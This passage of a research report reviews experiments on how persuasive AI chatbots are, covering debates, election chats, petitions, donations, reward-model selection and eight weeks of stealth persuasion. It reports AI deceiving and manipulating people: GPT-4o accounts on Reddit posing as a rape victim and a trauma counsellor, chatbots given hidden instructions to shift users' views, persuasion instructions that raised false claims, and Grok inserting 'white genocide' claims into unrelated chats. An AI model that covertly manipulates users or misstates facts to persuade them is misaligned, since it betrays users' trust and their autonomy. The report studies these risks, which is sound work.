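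By these estimates, elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople. AI's lead over the debaters was larger, at 4.6 points. It may be larger still, because the gap is 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

The chat software blocked copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI-written text, and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them slower than they would be if they could paste in prepared answers. Speed mattered a great deal. The AI sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to send about 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did about as well as coached debaters. The experiment therefore compares people and AI each working at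 their natural pace, as they would when competing outside it.

In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points. This weighs against another possible objection, that people persuade best through stories and sympathetic listening, while a contest over policy favours whoever knows more facts.

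The participants were volunteers earning about £12 an hour. Payment kept people in both the AI and the human conversations, so it is unlikely to explain why AI did better. But relying on paid volunteers could easily inflate the 13-point effect, because people who would never agree to such a chat may be harder to persuade. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, though these too included only people who had signed up.

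Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users were not paid and had not agreed to take part. The accounts appear to have changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. This suggests that AI can also persuade people outside paid surveys, but the forum attracts people who want to hear counterarguments. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so we can't tell how much of their success came from good arguments and how much from the authority those identities gave them.

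### What "superhuman" means here

These experiments show that AI is better than skilled humans at changing a stranger's stated opinion on a policy issue in one typed conversation of about 15 minutes. It beat the average of each expert group that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

In a stricter sense, "superhuman" means more persuasive than the best individual human. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human persuader who exceeded AI, and they estimate that persuaders within each group differed little in their true ability. This is good evidence, but it is less precise than the group averages because the 56 debaters held only about 18 analysed conversations each (1,030 in total), too few to measure any one person's skill exactly.

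The sample may also have missed the people who persuade best in typed conversation. World-class debaters train to win over judges by speaking, and canvassers usually speak to people too. Only the tournament winners were chosen for skill at typed persuasion, but they came from an ordinary online panel. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

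The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that such relationships can make text messages unusually effective. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may still be less persuasive than a friend or relative.

Speaking might help people more than it helps AI, since a person in the room can use rapport and standing. Two large studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues support this less than one might expect. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. The other found that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. Neither study compared an AI with an expert in person, so AI can't yet be called superhuman at face-to-face persuasion.

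### Conversations about candidates

People's views on policy are often easier to shift than their votes, because many people have not thought hard about policy. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments on voters in three national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American one, in which participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team told the chatbot which candidate each participant preferred and instructed it to stay respectful and factual. Participants rated the candidates on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

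| Election | Participants | Shift among people who initially favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | more than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

The two figures for Trump come from different accounts of the experiment. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026), gives 1.51 points. Gabriela Czarnek of Jagiellonian University, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. By either figure, the pro-Trump chatbot had less effect than the pro-Harris one. Vargiu and Nai report that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by an average of around 2 to 3 points across all participants.

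David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States also changed how they said they would vote. He added that intentions are not the same as votes (The Star's *Studies* (2025)).

The effect was probably smaller in America partly because voters already knew the candidates well. By late 2024 Trump had been the Republican nominee three times in a row, and almost all Americans presumably had an opinion of him. Vargiu and Nai report that a related experiment at around the same time, about a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, found double-digit effects on the same scale, which fits this explanation. The explanation also fits the finding that X's feed algorithm changed opinions about current events but not party loyalties.

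Even 3.9 points is large for an American presidential campaign. Waldron calls it about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, since an advertisement usually lasts less than a minute and can't respond to the viewer. A campaign would want to know how much each method achieves for its cost and for the number of people willing to take part, but these experiments did not measure either.

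Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The warning might have made them more guarded, in which case a chatbot that hid its purpose could have done better. Or it might have made them more willing to play along. The experiment can't show which happened, because everyone received the same warning.

### From opinions to signatures and money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act as well as change their survey answers. British participants were asked to sign real petitions for causes such as protecting trees, changing the voting system and ending a ban on work for asylum seekers. They chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to win their signature without revealing that aim, while a control group chatted about something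 neutral. A signature counted only if the participant went to a petition page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

In the first of two experiments, with 8,000 participants, the AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants and newer models and instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns in earlier petition experiments.

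Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the same group clicked 2.3 more times. The difference in clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The researchers had instructed the AI to get signatures, so donations and clicks were side effects, and the smaller changes in them don't establish that AI persuasion weakens as actions take more effort.

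A chatbot instructed to raise money can do much better. In the last of the four experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI on a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

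People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. The difference in pence is fairly precise, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

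Linch thinks the experiment overstates its results, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers' record supports this concern, since their firm raised an average of about £36.50 from each of 22,583 donors. Giving up part of an unexpected £1 bonus is much easier than giving £36.50 of one's own money, and canvassers may be better at the harder request because they have practised it for years.

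Other research on charitable giving has the same limitation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, found that short social media appeals by GPT-4.5 attracted slightly more donations than appeals by human writers who were not professional fundraisers, but participants had only 10 cents to give away. Nobody in any of these experiments faced a decision with serious consequences, such as handing over savings or refusing a medical treatment.

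Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first petition experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The effects on opinions and on signing were almost uncorrelated, which is awkward for research that measures only opinions. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for winning signatures, which let the model combine all the others freely, raised signing by 23.7 points.

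This means that a method's success at changing survey answers is weak evidence of how well it will change behaviour. Opinions and actions could still be related, because eight or 15 data points give only a rough estimate of a correlation. Every strategy also had a fairly similar effect on signing, which left little variation for opinions to predict.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who wants ancient woodland protected but has never signed anything about it needs a reason to act now, not a better argument. An AI could therefore have political effects without changing anyone's mind, by getting sympathisers to sign, donate or perhaps vote.

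### How much remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to answer the questions again. From the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). The table shows the effects in this group compared with the control chat.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up | Margin of error at the follow-up |
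|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. The effect of talking to AI had shrunk to about a seventh of its initial size, and its lead over humans had fallen to 1.5 points. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, so dropouts probably don't explain the difference between the two groups.

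The remaining effect suggests that some of the persuasion was real. Some participants may have moved their sliders to be polite, or because they guessed what the researchers wanted, but few people would keep that up for ten months. The decline is harder to interpret because there was only one follow-up. People may have been convinced and then drifted back as they forgot the arguments or met opposing ones. Part of the original 12.9 points may also have been politeness, which would have disappeared within a day.

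Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the American election experiment, roughly a third was left after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. These results may differ because of the topics as well as the time that passed. Someone who learns why a conspiracy theory is false may have little reason to return to it, whereas people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration.

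The effect on donations did not appear to last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the people who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to canvassers gave detectably more than the control group.

The charity still had the money from the first time. A signature, donation or vote counts even if the person's enthusiasm is gone a week later, so fading protects people much less against requests to act immediately than against attempts to change their long-term views. Repeated conversations might also sustain a change in opinion or add to it, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether they would. The quiz experiment suggests that an AI could lose influence if people keep catching it being wrong.

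## What makes AI persuasive, and whether it will keep improving

AI's lead over expert persuaders could come from the size of the models, training aimed at persuasion, the instructions the models receive, or what they know about the person. If size matters most, each new generation of models will be more persuasive, even if nobody intends it. If training or instructions matter most, the risk depends more on what developers and users choose to do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared all four in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions.

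### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

Participants chatted for about nine minutes on average and rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. The table shows how much other changes added on average.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain, in points | Gain in % |
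|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

The first two rows are forms of post-training, which is any training after a model's initial training on text. The largest gain from post-training reported in the paper was 51%, much bigger than these averages.

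A reward model scores another model's replies. To build one, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people, along with each person's opinion before and after. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the person's opinion. In the experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Suppose a resident says the new tram line will cost too much. One possible reply estimates the income from fares, another compares the tram with the cost of a new road, and a third concedes the point and talks about clean air. If the reward model predicts shifts of 2, 3 and 1 points respectively, the resident sees only the comparison with the road.

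A feed also scores candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones, but its score predicts clicks and replies, while this reward model predicts the change in belief.

With a reward model selecting its replies, a small open model (Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters) persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a strong persuader and avoid the safeguards of commercial systems. The gain for commercial models was smaller, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies were more alike. The researchers also selected only among replies written under the same instructions, and they expect selecting from a wider range of replies to work better.

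Teaching the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Imitating persuasive arguments made a small model's texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, while a further stage that taught it to prefer the better of two arguments added just 0.03. The 835 participants read finished texts and could not reply. The model had also been trained on conspiracy websites beforehand, so some of the gain from imitation may have come only from repairing its writing. In the same experiment, GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with most other research, so the *Science* results deserve more weight.

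Developers can also change a model's persuasiveness without announcing that they aim to. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were similar in size. Outsiders don't know what the company changed between them.

Personal information mattered much less than the public debate about political microtargeting suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, from telling the model what the participant thought to training the reward model on age, ideology and party, and none increased persuasion by more than 1 point. Personal information also made no significant difference in the corrected results of the debate experiment with GPT-4. One explanation is that most people respond similarly to the same arguments. Another is that any chatbot already adapts to what the person types, so a profile adds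 little that it could not learn by asking.

### What ten times more computing power buys

Across all the models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. As a formula:

**gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computing power)**

The best models of the time moved people by about 10.6 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a model with ten times their computing power should move people by about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times by about 13.8. Doubling the computing power would add only about half a point. To double the persuasive effect to 21.2 points, a model would need nearly seven tenfold increases (10.6 ÷ 1.59), or almost five million times the computing power.

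The slope is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13 points, and was estimated from models available by May 2025. Among commercial models alone, it was only 0.32 points and could have been zero. GPT-4.5 probably used several times as much computing power as GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive. Size seems to help, other things being equal, but differences in post-training can easily outweigh it.

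### Why limiting AI's speed erased its lead

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was more persuasive than seven other approaches, including storytelling. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience, also did worse than that simple instruction. People may be better than AI at these two techniques.

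Elite debaters did not catch up with AI after training with it, even though they made more factual claims. In the second of their four experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

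The researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as many words as a debater. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted its target length every day. If debaters averaged 54 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (54 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 50 words.

Under these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points. People talked to the slow AI for about as many turns as to the fast one, so the AI's usual lead does not come from keeping people in the conversation longer.

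The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, or claim density, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 came with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

### Whether the number of facts does the persuading

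This strong correlation does not establish that people change their minds because AI gives them more facts, since the limits changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims. A short reply has less room for explanation, and a long one that arrives instantly may leave people little time to think of objections. Participants' ratings of the slow AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points.

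Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways claims could persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If most of the effect comes from one well-chosen argument, an AI that learned to find it could persuade people in a few sentences.

The debaters' figures also fit poorly with a simple rule that more claims mean more persuasion. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about three claims to fewer than five. The slow AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. In the researchers' statistical model that included the slow AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims, although that gap could be due to chance. People may choose their facts better, or they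 may have some other strength that AI makes up for by making more claims.

A randomised experiment suggests that AI persuasion depends more on the quality of the facts than on their number. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

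Another group got replies of about half the usual length, with 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. The short replies did 2.7 points better, with a plausible range from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. In the *Science* experiments, each extra claim came with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the short replies should have done roughly 2.6 points worse, which is just outside the plausible range. That pattern may not carry over from policy opinions to conspiracy theories, where one awkward fact can undermine a whole belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence, but they have not yet tested this directly.

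Telling newer commercial models to use facts did not consistently make them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this instruction on models from four companies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 20.3 people in 100 with the instruction and 17.4 without it, while GPT-5 won over 11.0 with it and 20.4 without it. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers moved people no further than others. Those in which the AI urged a concrete action moved people the most, but this may be because the AI suggested action to people who were already starting to agree.

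Relevant evidence clearly makes AI more persuasive. The case that making more claims does so by itself is weaker, because no experiment has varied the number of claims while keeping their quality, length and speed the same.

### The cost in accuracy

When making more claims makes a system more persuasive, there is little incentive to check each one. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But instructing models to use facts and evidence reduced accuracy where it increased persuasion most. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Adding a reward model to the open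 models reduced accuracy by about 2 points.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information. Such a system would move people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

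Falsehood itself does not seem to make AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of making many claims quickly. This is mildly reassuring, because a developer could in principle correct them without losing much persuasive power. In the later experiments with human experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable.

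Participants could barely tell how much of what they were told was false. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of claims that were false. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

The question may have missed some doubts, since a person can think someone is mistaken without thinking they lied. Most participants had several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue and the software rematched participants with partners each time, so they had little chance to learn how reliable any one partner was. As the quiz experiment suggested, people who deal with the same chatbot repeatedly may learn that it is unreliable, even if they can't tell which of its claims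 are false.

### Whether newer models persuade better

The formula for computing power predicts slow growth, but it doesn't account for improvements in training. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment after three of the four companies had released new models, which provides a rough test of the effect of those improvements. The table shows how many people per hundred each model persuaded when the topic was raising the American minimum wage.

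| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because in August every chatbot argued against the higher wage, while in November each one argued against whatever the participant already believed. Grok 4 took part both times and its result fell by 2.0 points, which suggests that the second task was harder. Relative to Grok, Claude gained 2.8 points, GPT 4.8 and Gemini 1.5. These gains are about the size expected from one or more tenfold increases in computing power, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain much of them.

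Comparisons with campaign advertisements also suggest improvement. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In August 2025, the four chatbots won over an average of 20.3 people in 100 on university fees for illegal immigrants, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

The British experiments show no large increase in AI's persuasiveness since then. AI moved opinions by about 13 points in the contests with human experts, which ran until May 2026 and included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That is less than the 15.9 points estimated in 2025 for a system with every advantage, although the issues and measurements differed. Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026.

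Newer models seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the *Science* study's persuasion instructions and some of its issues, and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The comparison was not controlled, so the model may not be the only reason for the increase. If claims cause persuasion, a threefold increase should add about 4 points, since cutting claims to a third reduced the slow AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

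### Room to grow, and possible limits

The case that AI could become much more persuasive rests on its ability to learn from more conversations than any human could have. In *Persuasion Tools*, a speculative 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that many persuasion strategies fail because nobody has enough data to refine them. An AI with records of millions of conversations could learn that a certain sequence of questions, followed by a friendly change of subject, makes a particular kind of person more receptive a week later. It could also learn from each conversation as it happens, while past propagandists had only slow, unreliable feedback. Kokotajlo still expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too.

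A popular chatbot collects far more conversations than the 56,283 used for the *Science* study's reward model, but most of them don't include a measurement of the chatbot's users' opinions before and after. Without that measurement, a company can't easily tell what persuaded anyone. Purchases, donations and signatures are much easier to record, so large-scale training may make AI better at persuading people to act before it makes AI better at changing their views on policy.

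Another way around the shortage of data is to train the persuasive model on simulated people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a model with three billion parameters became much more persuasive to another language model through trial and error, though it stayed behind the leading models. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, track the simulated person's beliefs after every turn, so the persuader learns which of its messages helped. With either method, a tactic that works on a language model may not work on a person.

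Voice, video and long relationships might make AI more persuasive than short text chats can show. But if AI persuades by supplying information quickly, speech could make it less persuasive, because people usually speak more slowly than they read. Longer contact doesn't guarantee more influence either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that slipped in arguments for two months moved opinions about a tenth as far as a single open conversation did.

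Reading speed also limits how much text an AI can use to persuade someone. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate for adults, reading them takes about 8 of the conversation's 14 minutes. Three times as much text would take about 24 minutes to read. Further gains would have to come from better-chosen arguments or from people being willing to spend longer reading.

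People who already agree with a position also have less room to move. Someone at 85 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 15 points. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed to a position and 3.7 points among those who started fairly close to it. This ceiling limits the average effect an experiment can find, but it does little to protect people who disagree.

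A mathematical argument suggests that finding the best arguments may be hard even for a very capable machine. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, imagines a persuader who has a list of true facts and must choose which to reveal to raise the listener's belief in a claim above a set level. Each fact can change what the others mean, so the persuader can't just rate them one at a time. For example, a construction firm looks good for finishing its last tram line a year early, until the listener learns that it skipped the safety tests. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections.

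Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection of facts works, but no known method quickly finds a working selection in every case. Whether such a method could exist is the open question of P versus NP. The printed proof wrongly treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The conclusion still holds, because one can rewrite set cover, a known NP-complete problem, as a choice of facts.

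This result sets only a weak limit on persuasion, because it concerns the hardest cases. Wojtowicz points out that others are easy, such as picking the most favourable examples from data. A persuader also needs only a good selection, not the best one. If anything, the result helps to explain AI's advantage, because machines can search through facts much more easily than people can, while a listener can adopt a finished argument with little effort.

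The known methods would probably bring moderate growth in how much one text conversation can change policy opinions. A tenfold increase in computing power might add 1.6 points, a reward model might add less than 1, and tripling the number of claims might add about 4. Even if these gains added up, they would raise the average effect from about 13 points to less than 20. They probably overlap, because larger models and reward models seem to work partly by producing more claims. A much larger increase would need a strategy that nobody has yet demonstrated, though the experiments can't rule one out.

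Better arguments may matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the approaches from which people said they learned more also moved their opinions further (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but did not produce more signatures (−0.15). Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and asking for small commitments first raised it by 20.6. All eight strategies had fairly similar effects, so a better technique might not add much. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle is getting people to talk to the AI at all.

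## How often AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion described so far guaranteed exposure by paying people to have the conversation. In ordinary life, someone has to open a chatbot for their own reasons, the subject has to come up, and the chatbot has to take a side. Each condition shrinks the audience. Suppose half of a city's residents use chatbots, one in ten of those users mentions the new tram line in a given month, and the chatbot argues for the tram in one in ten of those conversations. Then one resident in 200 hears the argument. Even if the argument raises support among those residents by 8 points, average support across the city rises by only 0.04 points.

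In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The claim about changing views fits the results on well-known candidates better than those on policy, where AI shifted the views of people who disagreed by more than average. The claim about attention now has direct experimental support.

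### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Stealth persuasion inserts arguments into conversations about other topics, while overt persuasion takes place in conversations openly meant to change someone's view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla of Columbia and Yale tested both on people from the same sample.

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand signed up. The researchers had built their own chatbot service, which ran on two existing language models and offered web search, voice and file uploads. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants earned money for using the service on tasks such as planning trips, so that they would be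 familiar with it before any persuasion began. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot had to wait for a natural opening, such as a mention of jobs, taxes or automation, and then add a sentence or two for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. If no opening came up, it was not to raise the policy. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of the policy, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

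| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| On a yes-or-no question, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

Margins of error are in brackets. For the last row, Velez and colleagues treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against it. The stealth effect of 0.034 is barely statistically significant, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

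### Why the quiet arguments did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly two per person over the eight weeks.

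Some people in the stealth group never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, but that explains only part of the gap. Being in the group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51, as in the tram example in the first section, gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who heard it. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

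One likely reason is that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a conversation. The sentences that named the policy totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who got the message was 0.14 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence of fading, because these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

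Poor arguments are a less likely explanation for the small effect in the main test. In a separate test of single overt conversations about a basic income, both models moved people by more than half a standard deviation. Hiding the aim does not seem to be the main problem either, because a hidden motive worked reasonably well once people were discussing the subject. During the four weeks of practice, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main test, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

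Hearing the argument more often made no detectable difference to how far people's views moved. The researchers used the practice conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them, then compared the top and bottom thirds. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78. That is a difference of about one conversation in two months, so the comparison can't show what 20 or 50 conversations would do.

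### What a company would risk by trying it

Participants partly noticed the persuasion. The stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because raising a topic more often or arguing harder would persuade more people but also be easier to detect.

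In an extreme case in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were obvious and soon made the news.

The experiment's evidence for a commercial penalty is weaker than its evidence on opinions. People in the stealth group said they were less keen to continue, but over the eight weeks they sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot about as much. They also earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, which may have kept annoyed users from leaving. Users outside the experiment might leave sooner, or stay because switching is a nuisance.

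Other features of the design could have biased the main result in either direction. Velez and colleagues chose a policy that few Americans have firm opinions about and that comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They also paid people to chat and added features that created openings for persuasion. They would expect an even smaller effect on views about abortion or a presidential race. On the other hand, their instruction was deliberately mild, they did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Four weeks is also a short time to come to rely on an assistant.

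A company could try to shift its users' politics left or right in general, instead of their views on one policy, which would give it many more opportunities to influence them. Its chatbot's answers would then change across many subjects, so outside auditors who regularly asked the same questions would have more chances to notice. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later but didn't because the first effect was so small. We don't know how long that effect lasted.

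### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

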